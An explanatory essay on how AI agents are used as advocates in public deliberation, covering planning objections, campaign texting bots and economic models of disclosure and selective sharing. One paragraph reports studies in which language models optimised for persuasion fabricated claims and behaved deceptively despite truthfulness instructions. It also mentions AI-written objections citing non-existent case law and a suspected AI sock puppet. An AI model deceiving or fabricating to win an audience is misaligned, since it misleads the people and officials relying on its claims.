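# Public deliberation when every side delegates its arguments to AI agents

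## How public argument is being handed to AI agents

In public deliberation, people who have to live with a common decision exchange reasons to try to work out what it should be. This happens in planning consultations, election campaigns, regulators' comment periods, newspapers and online forums. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now write an objection, answer a voter's question, reply to the other side, or condense thousands of submissions for the official who has to read them. In 2026, some rival sides used them at the same time. Researchers, campaigners and officials disagree about how this affects the quality of public argument and the legitimacy of the resulting decisions.

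### The parts of a planning dispute

Cardiff Council wants to sell a park-and-ride site in the suburb of Llanrumney to a developer, Curtis Hall, which plans to build a very large data centre there. *An AI sock puppet might be Cardiff data centre’s only supporter* (Gogarty, 2026) reported more than 3,000 objections and two listed comments in support, one of them apparently misfiled. Residents feared noise, the loss of parking for hospital staff and patients, and emissions from the gas turbines that would run the site until it had a grid connection. Shortly before the planning committee met in November 2026, a supporter named Tomos Owen appeared in the local Facebook group. Members ran his profile picture through a detector, which flagged it as AI-generated. The account was days old, and most of its friends looked like bots. The developer's PR representatives told Gogarty that the account had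 nothing to do with them. Detectors make mistakes, and a fake face does not prove that software wrote the posts, but the residents arguing with the account had no way to find out who was behind it.

Automation is better documented among objectors. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident who sent more than 500 apparently AI-written emails against a housing scheme in the Midlands, including an error-strewn 160-page "report" on the applicant's 35-page transport statement. Another objector, to a scheme of 160 homes, accidentally sent the council an entire ChatGPT conversation. The resident had started with their own concerns and then asked whether there was anything to add, and ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and cumulative impact. Longwall is a newsletter that argues for quicker planning decisions, and it picked its cases accordingly,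 but there is other evidence of the trend. The Planning Advisory Service (PAS), which supports English councils, has written instructions for chatbots, titled *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. According to the guidelines, councils report growing numbers of AI-generated submissions, some far too long and some citing policy or case law that does not exist.

Councils have begun using AI to analyse consultation responses. Planners in Greater Cambridge and the University of Liverpool built PlanAI, a tool that summarises the responses, with support from the housing ministry, MHCLG. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that the first trial cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. That figure excludes redacting and formatting, which took some councils two to three weeks. Officers in Greenwich, who had 3,000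 comments from 600 respondents, found that the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies. Some of the pilot's early thematic reports did not show how many people had raised each issue. Greater Cambridge let respondents opt out of the AI analysis, and staff read the responses of the roughly 5% who did.

These disputes include a possible fake supporter, objectors using chatbots, and an official who first sees the public's arguments in a machine summary. No single dispute had software in every role.

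### Who speaks for whom

An AI advocate is an AI agent instructed to argue for a position on behalf of someone else. The person or organisation it argues for is its principal. The advocate's audience is the people whose beliefs or decisions it is meant to influence, such as a planning committee or the members of a Facebook group. The supplier is the company that builds and controls the underlying model. A vendor is a firm that adapts another company's model for use in campaigns. The distinction matters because rival vendors may depend on the same supplier.

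"Agent" is the loosest of these words. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a report by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert on a 2025 symposium in Oxford, contrasts systems that produce content with agents that act and respond to changing surroundings. It draws on a 1995 definition by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, under which an agent works without step-by-step direction, communicates with others, reacts to its environment and pursues goals. Systems meet this definition to different degrees. A system that runs thousands of text conversations and composes each reply without a person's approval meets it much more fully than a chatbot that drafts one letter on request.

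Agents enter public argument in four arrangements, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

In the most familiar case, an AI agent tries to persuade people. A campaign or company sets the goal, and the agent succeeds if people in the audience change their minds or turn out to vote.

An agent that speaks for one person in a forum succeeds if it says what that person would have said. It could be very persuasive and still represent the person badly, if it won the argument with reasons they do not hold. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) call this use of agents AI-delegated deliberation, and they built a public platform to study it. They distinguish it from AI that mediates between people who are themselves taking part.

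Agents can also argue with each other. Two advocates may debate before a human judge, or many agents may post and reply to one another, with or without people watching. The value of the exchange depends on whether anyone with a stake in the issue reads it and whether the agents' positions can change in response to arguments.

Finally, agents read arguments for their users, as PlanAI does for planning officers. The agent's summary determines which arguments reach the person who will judge them, though the agent itself doesn't argue for a side. This arrangement combines easily with the others. For example, a resident's agent can write to a council's agent, which then gives a person a one-line summary.

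### What deliberation is supposed to achieve

Political theorists ask three things of deliberation. It should produce better-founded judgements by exposing people to facts and objections they would not have come across alone. It should involve mutual justification, meaning that each side must give the others reasons they can weigh and must answer their replies. And it should make the outcome legitimate, so that those who lose have grounds to accept a decision they dislike.

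As Longwall explains, English planning officers give an issue the same consideration whether one person raises it or dozens do. Officially, then, a resident should gain nothing by sending 500 emails. In practice, officers must read and record them all, and the volume makes it harder to see what people really care about.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, calls the ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, since each registered voter counts once. He does not recommend it for land-use planning, because a yes-or-no vote cannot set a noise limit or choose a water source. He suspects that residents often went to the ballot because the ordinary process looked closed to them. That process was unrepresentative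 well before chatbots. Sanchez cites a study of 115 Californian cities in which the people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more often homeowners than their neighbours. AI advocates should be compared with these existing hearings rather than with an ideal assembly.

Much of the research on AI advocates measures only the first of the three aims, better-founded judgement, and measures it as truth-tracking, the tendency of a process of argument to move its audience towards correct beliefs where there is a fact of the matter. The Cardiff dispute involves plenty of such facts, including how long the grid connection will take, what the turbines will emit, and how loud the site will be at the new housing estate a couple of hundred metres away. An engineer could in principle check these. No measurement can settle whether Llanrumney ought to put up with the noise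 for the sake of the Welsh digital economy. Argument can still help with that question by exposing a false premise, showing that someone applies a principle only when it suits them, or raising a burden that the other side had overlooked. But two people may agree on all the facts and still disagree about the data centre, and no experimenter can mark one of them wrong. A finding that AI advocates make audiences more or less accurate therefore applies directly to the factual part of a dispute and only indirectly to the rest.

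### From scripts to conversation

For years, anyone who wanted to automate public argument had to choose between volume and responsiveness. Scripted bots could post the same message any number of times but could not answer a question. Paid commenters could and did answer, as when staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on social media in 2016, but each of them needed a wage.

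When the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on internet regulation in 2017, both sides automated their advocacy with software that could not discuss the subject. Broadband providers fraudulently orchestrated millions of comments against regulation, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour, as Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders recount in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier on Security, February 2026). Officials could discount such mass comments because they were generic. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models remove this filter because they can tailor each comment at almost no cost. They cite a 2025 estimate that a fifth of submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, already involved AI assistance.

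Political campaigns began using AI to hold conversations with voters at the end of 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that an AI caller named Ashley had made thousands of calls to voters for Shamaine Daniels, a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania. The companies behind Ashley said that no campaign had used interactive, individually tailored AI calls before.

### What was in use in 2026

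By the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns' AI agents usually communicated with voters by text message. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that a person still almost always writes and sends the first text. The agent takes over when somebody replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, it runs on a language model that the campaign has given approved material and instructions for engaging voters. Tom Carroll, co-founder of the vendor Convos, told Deseret News (2026) that the company builds its chatbots from a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, and that voters can text the number again at any time until the election. Convos also tells the campaign which questions and frustrations come up most, so the campaign can use the conversations for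 market research as well as advocacy.

The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced its sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions about liberal candidate Chris Taylor's record. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, about 1%, responded. Taylor won easily, but these figures don't show that the chatbot helped. Her campaign said it could not control outside groups' activity, so the agent's principal was Defend Our Courts, and the agent was promoting a candidate who had not instructed it.

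Other vendors' figures are similar. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July. He said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those go on for ten texts or more, which means that 0.5–2% of recipients have a long exchange with a machine. These figures come from a company that sells the service, and nobody has a reliable count of the campaigns involved, partly because clients prefer to keep quiet about it. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than a hundred in 2026 and had reached roughly half that target by July.

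Both parties used the technique, though Republicans seem to have taken it up faster. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lack local consent. He still used the chatbots, saying that voters should feel listened to, but called it probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Some of the older texting companies oppose the practice. Josh Justice, who runs one, said he did not think it ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters at all, though a disclaimer would make it "a lot better".

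When two rival campaigns use AI agents to text the same voter, each agent has its own private conversation with that voter. Neither agent has to answer the other's claims unless the voter repeats them.

AI agents meet on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026 for agents to post, comment and vote while people watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments there from about 185,000 active agents. Little of this is advocacy on anyone's behalf, and observers dispute how much of it the agents' owners wrote or directed. Meta bought the site in March. In October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted billions of the company's Muse assistants to work together in a network (Yildirim, 2026, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*). He was talking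 about getting things done for people and businesses, and it is still unclear what the assistants would say to one another. Assistants that can arrange a delivery date for their users could presumably also pass on a political argument.

### Four views of what follows

The most hopeful view is that equally capable advocates will expose each other's errors and bring the audience closer to the truth than either side would alone. Others expect cheap persuasion to favour whoever can afford the most of it or controls the models, and to force each side to escalate because the other does. Sceptics reply that people are hard to persuade and mostly not paying attention, so the effects found in experiments will largely disappear outside them. Some also hold that arguing by proxy changes deliberation whatever the outcome, because giving reasons and answering for them is part of what citizens owe one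 another.

Optimists and those who fear an arms race disagree about whether true claims are easier to defend than false ones, and by enough to offset the extra messages a richer principal can send. They also disagree about whether audiences will hear both sides. Texting campaigns don't ensure this, and a forum would have to. Schneier and Sanders observe that AI companies profit whichever side pulls ahead. A company whose model runs both advocates could also tilt the contest without either principal noticing.

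Sceptics disagree with both camps about the size of the effect. If about 99% of recipients never reply, even a very persuasive agent may change few votes, though a few can be enough to decide a close race.

No finding about accuracy would satisfy people who object to proxies. The resident whose chatbot suggested flood risk may well have been living on a flood plain, but even a correct warning about the site would have misled the council about what was worrying the resident.

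## The case that equally equipped advocates bring out the truth

The hope that rival advocates will correct each other is much older than AI. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave it its best-known defence in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging a matter that isn't self-evident, and that the hundredth is only comparatively capable. He argued that people make up for this by correcting their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience alone is not enough, because few facts have an obvious meaning and people have to argue about what they mean.

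Mill considered three possibilities for an unpopular opinion. It may be true, in which case silencing it deprives everyone of the truth. It may be false, but people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own beliefs. Most often, he thought, it and the prevailing opinion each contain part of the truth, and hardly anyone is impartial enough to combine the parts without hearing the two sides argue.

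The contest works only if both sides have capable defenders. Mill wrote that unless people defend opposing political views "with equal talent and energy", one side is sure to outweigh the other. AI advocates seem to help here, because residents who could never have afforded a planning consultant can now ask a chatbot to critique a developer's transport statement. Mill also advised people who cannot find an opponent to imagine one and to supply the strongest arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up", which language models do on demand.

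Other parts of Mill's argument fit AI advocates less well. He wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those "who actually believe them", whereas an AI advocate argues for whatever its principal chooses. He did not expect debate to convert partisans, and thought it often hardened them. The benefit goes to disinterested bystanders who listen to both sides, so a voter who hears from only one campaign's texting agent misses it. Mill also dismissed as "idle sentimentality" the idea that truth has some inherent power to prevail against persecution. He thought its real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it over the ages, which is little help to a planning committee that has to vote on a particular evening.

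Economists have since tried to work out when competition between advocates would inform a single decision.

### Evidence that nobody can fake

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition brings out all the relevant information. They assumed evidence is verifiable, so an advocate can withhold a document but cannot forge one.

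Suppose the Cardiff developer had commissioned a noise survey and the council knew about it. A developer with an excellent result would publish it, so the council would take silence to mean that the result was less than excellent. That would give a developer with a fairly good result a reason to publish too. The same reasoning applies to a mediocre result, and so on down, until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. It requires only one advocate, so competition may be unnecessary. But it works only if the council knows that the evidence exists, knows what the developer wants, and draws the right conclusion from silence.

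A rival advocate can help the facts come out even when the audience is less astute. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise Milgrom and Roberts' result on competition. If, whatever the facts turn out to be, at least one advocate wants them known, then all the facts are revealed in the only equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.) If the residents also had a copy of the noise survey, they would publish a bad result and the developer would publish a good one. The committee would see the survey either way and would not need to interpret anyone's silence.

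Having many advocates does not satisfy this condition if they all want to hide the same thing. Two developers promoting data centres on different sites might both want to keep the council from learning how often grid connections run late. A resident might bring this up, but adding a third developer would not help. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough to protect an unsophisticated or badly informed audience when the advocates' interests are not sufficiently opposed.

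### Rivals who choose what to investigate

Milgrom and Roberts assume that advocates already hold their evidence. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) instead let each advocate choose which studies to commission, and the audience sees the results. Advocates can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it, even if they would rather the audience knew less. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that an outcome in which the audience is only partly informed cannot be an equilibrium if some advocate would gain from a more informative one, because that advocate could supply the extra information alone. More rivals, or rivals with more sharply opposed aims, therefore tend to leave the audience better informed.

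This works only if each advocate has wide enough access to information. Whatever the others reveal, each advocate must be able to produce alone any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this condition "Blackwell-connected".

They use an example of two drug companies to show how competition can fail without it. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective for them. Each company can either let patients find out whether its own drug suits them or publish nothing.

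If neither company publishes, each sells to 25% of patients. If both publish, each sells to 34%, because cautious patients who find a suitable drug now buy it. But if only one publishes, its sales fall to 20%, because most patients learn that its drug doesn't suit them, and its competitor's sales rise to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by not publishing, whatever the other does, so neither publishes and patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would publish.

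The problem goes away if each company can also test the other's drug, since each would gladly publish the results for its competitor's drug. Public disputes vary in whether each side can gather the evidence itself. Residents can count the traffic on a public road, but they may depend on the developer to learn which turbines it intends to install.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) gives the most optimistic result. It considers advocates with exactly opposed interests. For example, two lobbyists might commission independent reports to persuade a politician to vote opposite ways on a climate bill. Either lobbyist could reveal everything, so neither will accept less than it would get under full revelation. If the politician is only partly informed, one lobbyist usually does better than it would under full revelation and the other does worse, so the one doing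 worse has a reason to reveal more. Apart from some special cases, every equilibrium ends in full revelation. A version of this result holds even if each lobbyist can run only one kind of study, as long as it can repeat the study as often as it likes. If the choice of studies is very limited, the result fails, and competition can reduce what the politician learns.

Another argument for advocates concerns effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 model by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in which a decision maker cannot see how hard investigators work and can tie their pay only to the final decision. In this model, hiring two advocates with opposed interests either produces more information than hiring one neutral investigator or costs less.

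### A test with students

In an experiment also called *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) had 197 University of Arizona students play a persuasion game. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls. A "receiver", who could not see the ball, earned money for guessing its colour.

In one version, a single "sender" earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender could not lie but could choose how to inform the receiver. One option was an accurate device that always reported the ball's true colour. Another was a biased device that always reported a red ball as red but also reported a blue ball as red 20% of the time. The sender could also provide no information. The receiver saw which option the sender had picked.

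The other version added a second sender, who earned money when the receiver guessed blue. This sender saw the first sender's device and its report, then chose from a mirror-image set of devices. In theory, the first sender should use the biased device when alone and the accurate one when expecting a rival to respond.

Wu and Ye found that an ideal reasoner could have guessed correctly from the information provided 87.9% of the time with one sender and 95.6% with two. The receivers actually guessed correctly 86% of the time with one sender and 93% with two. Always guessing blue would succeed 70% of the time.

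First senders used the biased device less often when they had a rival, but they still chose it more often than the accurate one. About 73% of the gain in information from competition came from what the second sender added. Wu and Ye's explanation for the remaining bias is that first senders did as well with the biased device as with the accurate one, because rivals sometimes failed to counter a slanted report and receivers sometimes ignored the counter.

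AI advocates would probably miss fewer chances to counter a slanted report, though the audience could still ignore them. The game was also much easier to follow than a real dispute, because receivers always saw both reports and knew exactly how each device was biased, and senders could not misstate results. Experiments on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge, come closer to ordinary argument.

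### How an advocate decides what to hide

Unravelling depends on the audience knowing that an advocate has evidence, but a committee often can't tell whether a developer is hiding a survey or never commissioned one. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) analyses this situation and adds the costs of revealing and withholding evidence.

Suppose the advocates are arguing over a factual yes-or-no question, such as whether a data centre will stay within a noise limit. Everyone starts with the same probability, π, that the answer is "yes". Each advocate obtains evidence with probability p. An advocate with evidence forms a private belief s, the probability of "yes" given that evidence. It can show the evidence or pretend to have none. Advocates cannot fake evidence, and an advocate without any cannot prove that it has none.

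The advocate's payoff is:

b × (the audience's final belief) − c, where it pays c only if it discloses.

The developer's advocate wants the audience to believe that the site will be quiet, so its b is +1. The residents' advocate has a b of −1. A positive c is a disclosure cost, which is what an advocate loses by revealing evidence, such as lawyers' time or a trade secret. A negative c is a concealment cost, which is what an advocate loses by withholding evidence. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the US road safety regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. If an advocate faces both kinds of cost, c is the disclosure cost minus the concealment cost.

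Suppose first that the developer's advocate is alone. If it shows its evidence, the audience comes to share its belief, s. If it stays silent, the audience's belief doesn't depend on how bad the hidden evidence is. The advocate therefore shows everything above some threshold t and hides everything below it.

The audience knows this and interprets silence accordingly. The advocate may have found nothing, in which case the audience should stay at π. Or it may be hiding something below t, in which case the audience should move to the average of the beliefs below t. Weighting the two explanations by their probabilities gives:

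belief after silence = [(1 − p) × π + p × F(t) × m(t)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × F(t)]

Here F(t) is the probability that a piece of evidence falls below t, and m(t) is the average belief among those that do. At the threshold, the advocate gains as much from disclosing as from staying silent, so t − c equals the belief after silence.

For a worked example, let π be 1/2 and let the private beliefs be spread evenly between 0 and 1. F(t) is then simply t, and m(t) is t/2. If p is 0.5 and disclosure is free, the condition reduces to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives a threshold of √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Changing the probability of having evidence, or the cost, moves the threshold:

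| Probability of having evidence | Cost | Advocate hides beliefs below | Audience's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| 0.9 | none | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to disclose | 0.518 | 0.418 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to conceal | 0.318 | 0.418 |

In the first case, the advocate will show mildly unfavourable evidence that puts the chance of a quiet site at 0.45, because the audience would put it at 0.414 if the advocate stayed silent. When the audience thinks the advocate very probably has evidence, silence looks more suspicious and the advocate reveals more. A disclosure cost makes the advocate reveal less. At a cost of 0.1, the advocate hides even slightly favourable evidence, because the gain from showing it is smaller than the cost.

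### When a rival makes an advocate quieter

If a second advocate investigates the same question independently and disclosure is free, the first advocate's threshold stays at 0.414, whether the second is an ally or an opponent. The audience is better off because it hears from two sources, but the competition does not make the first advocate disclose any more.

Kartik and colleagues explain this with a theorem from their earlier work. When two people hold different beliefs, each expects new evidence to move the other, on average, towards their own view. An advocate with evidence exactly at the 0.414 threshold has the same belief as an audience that has heard nothing from that advocate. The advocate therefore has no reason to expect the second advocate's evidence to shift the audience either way.

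When disclosure has a cost, the two beliefs differ. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the advocate at the threshold believes 0.518, while silence leaves the audience at 0.418. The advocate therefore thinks the audience is too pessimistic, and the second advocate's evidence will probably correct some of that without the first having to disclose anything. This makes silence more attractive and raises the threshold. The second advocate reasons the same way, so their disclosures are strategic substitutes: the more one reveals, the less the other does. This happens even between opponents, because each expects genuine evidence to pull the audience towards its own private belief, whoever provides it.

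With a concealment cost of 0.1, the advocate at the threshold has a belief of only 0.318, and silence again leaves the audience's belief at 0.418. The audience is now too optimistic, and the advocate expects the second advocate's evidence to lower its belief. Hiding the evidence becomes less worthwhile, so the threshold falls. Disclosures are strategic complements, meaning each advocate reveals more when the other does. In this model, extra advocates always help the audience if disclosure is free or concealment has a cost.

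When disclosing evidence reduces an advocate's payoff, adding a second advocate can leave the audience worse off. In Kartik and colleagues' example, the audience estimates whether the answer is yes (1) or no (0), and its loss is the square of its error. Each advocate has an 80% chance of holding evidence, which supports a belief in "yes" of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, and disclosing it reduces the advocate's payoff by 0.36. A single advocate who wants the audience to believe "yes" shows evidence at 0.7 or 1, and the audience's average loss is 0.1864. With an opponent, each advocate shows only evidence that settles the question in its favour and withholds moderately favourable evidence, and the average loss rises slightly to 0.19.

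Lowering the cost of disclosure can do the same damage. At a cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the opponent never discloses, so the first advocate behaves as if it were alone and the loss is 0.1864. At a cost of 0.36, the opponent finds it worthwhile to show conclusive evidence. The first advocate then withholds its evidence at 0.7, and the loss rises to 0.19. These examples show that the effect is possible but not that it is common. At a high enough cost, nobody would disclose anything, and the audience would be even worse off.

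When disclosure is costly, a second source of information could hurt the audience even if that source is not an advocate. For example, a free but limited fact-checking service could make an advocate less willing to disclose its evidence.

All of this assumes that the advocates investigate independently. Kartik and colleagues also consider a case with no costs in which opposed advocates may both hold the same piece of evidence. Each then discloses less than it would alone. If neither side produces the noise survey, the audience cannot tell whether the developer is hiding a bad result or the residents are hiding a good one, so silence counts less against either of them. In the worked example, if each side has a 0.5 chance of holding the survey, the developer's threshold rises from 0.414 to 0.5. The audience still gains from hearing both sides in this example, because the residents publish the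 results that the developer would hide. But in other cases, and for some decisions, an audience would do better with one advocate than with both.

### When advocates can lie

So far, the advocates can hide evidence but cannot misreport it. In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2021) studies two opposed advocates who both know the truth and can misstate it, but who face a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The penalty might be the effort of making a false claim convincing, or the expected damage to the advocate's reputation. The audience hears both reports and chooses between two options.

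Misreporting occurs in every equilibrium of this model. In some equilibria the audience still learns enough to choose correctly, but Vaccari rejects these because they require the audience to interpret unexpected reports in implausible ways. In the equilibria he considers reasonable, each advocate sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, so the audience learns the truth only some of the time. It is most likely to learn the truth when the facts strongly favour one option and least likely when they are finely balanced. This is discouraging for public deliberation because people most need help with finely balanced questions.

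If the advocates are evenly matched, the audience does best to follow the more extreme of their conflicting reports. The advocates therefore still have an incentive to exaggerate.

Vaccari applies the model to courts. The economist Hyun Song Shin had earlier shown that when evidence is fully verifiable, an adversarial procedure, with an advocate for each side, always informs the court better than an inquisitorial one, in which the judge investigates. Shin suspected that this result depended on verifiability, and Vaccari confirms that the inquisitorial procedure can be better when the parties can misreport.

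### What AI advocates change

Some researchers have applied the theory to AI. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) treats AI systems as rival persuaders and finds that competition can force them to be fully informative in equilibrium. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the idea to systems that communicate privately with each user, and finds that in a personalised market, rivals have to reveal full information to win the user and so cannot exploit the private channel. Political texting lacks much of that pressure, because voters do not look for the campaign that informs them best, and a campaign can text people who never hear from its opponent.

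AI advocates make several of the optimists' assumptions more realistic, most obviously the assumption that the sides are equally skilled. If a residents' group and a developer can use similar models, the gap between them in drafting and research narrows, although the developer can still pay for more of both.

Easier search matters at least as much. An AI advocate can read thousands of pages of public records, which raises the probability that it has relevant evidence. In the worked example, the advocate hides evidence that falls below a threshold, and raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.414 to 0.240. But the threshold depends on what the audience believes about the advocate's search. If the advocate has read everything and the audience still puts the probability at 0.5, it can keep hiding everything below 0.414. A forum could therefore benefit more from better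 search tools by requiring advocates to say what they had looked at.

Search tools also let each side investigate the other's claims, which brings a dispute closer to Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition, but they don't help with records that only one side holds. They may also weaken the effort-based case for advocates, which assumes that investigators will slack off unless they have a stake in the result. If a thorough search takes almost no effort, a neutral AI investigator might do as well as two partisan ones.

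AI's effect on the cost of disclosure is harder to predict. AI makes it cheaper to prepare evidence for publication, but it doesn't reduce the cost of giving away a trade secret. If disclosure becomes practically free, rivals stop discouraging each other from revealing evidence, but Kartik and colleagues' example shows that a partial reduction in cost can backfire. In their model, raising the cost of concealment is a safer way to encourage disclosure, and a duty to reveal adverse evidence would be one way to do that.

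Verifiability is under much more strain, as the invented case law in some planning objections shows. Optimising models to persuade can make this worse. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that language models optimised to win over an audience developed misaligned behaviour even when explicitly instructed to remain truthful. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train models solely to shift another party's beliefs, and fabrications per game more than quadrupled. They also found ways to reduce the problem, but a vendor that rewards its agents only for changing minds should expect more fabrication.

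A rival's AI advocate can expose some fabrications in seconds, for example by looking up a cited court case and telling the committee that it doesn't exist. It cannot easily check a resident's account of last night's noise or a developer's description of a private conversation with the grid operator. Competition will probably work better for claims based on public documents than for those that rest on somebody's word.

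Advocates are also less likely to investigate independently when both run on the same supplier's model and use the same search engine. They may find the same documents and overlook the same ones. If they do, neither can correct the other's omissions, and the incentive to stay silent about a shared document also applies.

The assumption furthest from current practice is that the audience can process everything it receives without effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica in effect assume this when they rule out an advocate drowning out the others with useless messages. Planning officers with hundreds of pages to read cannot process everything, and an AI summary may leave out a decisive piece of evidence. In the models, an advocate can never reduce what its rival reveals, but a real advocate can send so much material that nobody reaches the rival's evidence.

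## The case that cheap persuasion rewards volume and control

The pessimists' case does not depend on AI advocates lying, because an advocate can mislead people by choosing which true things to show them. The best-known model of this comes from the history of tobacco.

### Misleading people with genuine results

In December 1953, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed on a response to research linking smoking with cancer. They funded a research committee that, according to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, mainly sought out and promoted science that cast doubt on the link. In 1954, the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call part of this strategy selective sharing, which means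 passing on only the genuine findings that favour one side. They built a simulation to test whether it could work on people who reason well.

In the simulation, scientists compare two options, such as an old and a new medical treatment. They know the old one succeeds half the time. The new one is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, those who favour the new option try it a fixed number of times and share the results with colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

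In a model by Weatherall and colleagues, scientists test a new option and policymakers run no tests of their own. The policymakers start out sceptical of the option and learn from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on only those in which the option did badly. Under many conditions, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

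The policymakers apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result they receive. An unlucky run of trials is real evidence against the new option, so they are right to lose some confidence when they see one. But the propagandist sends them only unlucky runs, and they mistakenly treat these as a fair sample of all the trials.

Suppose scientists run 100 studies of ten trials each on an option that succeeds 60% of the time, and compare it with an alternative known to succeed 50% of the time. By chance, about 63 studies will favour the better option, 17 will go against it and 20 will tie. A policymaker who reads ten typical studies sees about 60 successes in 100 trials. The propagandist then sends all 17 unfavourable studies, which average 3.6 successes each. The policymaker's total is now about 121 successes in 270 trials, or 45%, so the better option looks worse than the alternative. To get back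 to 50%, the policymaker would have to read about 24 typical studies instead of ten.

Some of the unfavourable studies may reach the policymaker twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this in their main simulations because repetition often makes evidence more influential. When they removed the duplicates, the propagandist had less influence, but the pattern was the same.

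Policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists, when one option was much better than the other, and when each study was large. Large studies rarely favor the worse option, so a propagandist has few misleading results to share. More research did not reliably help, because if policymakers keep listening to the same number of scientists, extra studies can give the propagandist more misleading results.

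Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's belief in the better option changes each round as follows:

new belief = (effect of propagandist) × (effect of scientists) × old belief

The scientists' effect is always above 1 and the propagandist's is always below 1. If their product is below 1, the policymaker's belief gets less accurate with every round. Earlier work with similar models found that long disagreement often helps scientists by stopping them from settling on the wrong answer too soon. Weatherall and colleagues found that the same delay can harm the public by giving the propagandist more time.

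A propagandist can also run its own studies and publish only the favourable ones, which works best when each study is as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials of the option that succeeds 60% of the time, it could run 1,000 single-trial studies and publish only the 400 or so failures, making it look as if the option never worked. If it ran one study of 1,000 trials, it would almost certainly have nothing favourable to publish. In a planning dispute, either side could similarly record noise a minute at a time and publish only the loudest or quietest minutes.

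Weatherall and colleagues consider selective sharing the better strategy in many cases because it is cheap, hard to detect, and doesn't require fraud. Most of the effort used to go into finding the right studies, which an AI advocate can do in minutes.

### What a second selective advocate restores

An optimist would respond by adding an advocate for the other side. In the example of 100 studies, if both advocates have unlimited room, one publishes the 63 favourable studies and the other publishes the 17 unfavourable ones, so only the ties are missing. The audience sees a success rate of about 62.5%, close to the true 60%, even though neither advocate tried to be fair.

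But if a forum gives each side room for ten studies, the audience sees ten for the better option and ten against, and anyone who counts them will think the evidence is even. A more careful reader who added up the trials would find about 53% successes if each side chose typical studies from its pile, and about 59% if each chose its most extreme ones. Equal room therefore misleads people who count studies much more than people who add up the trials.

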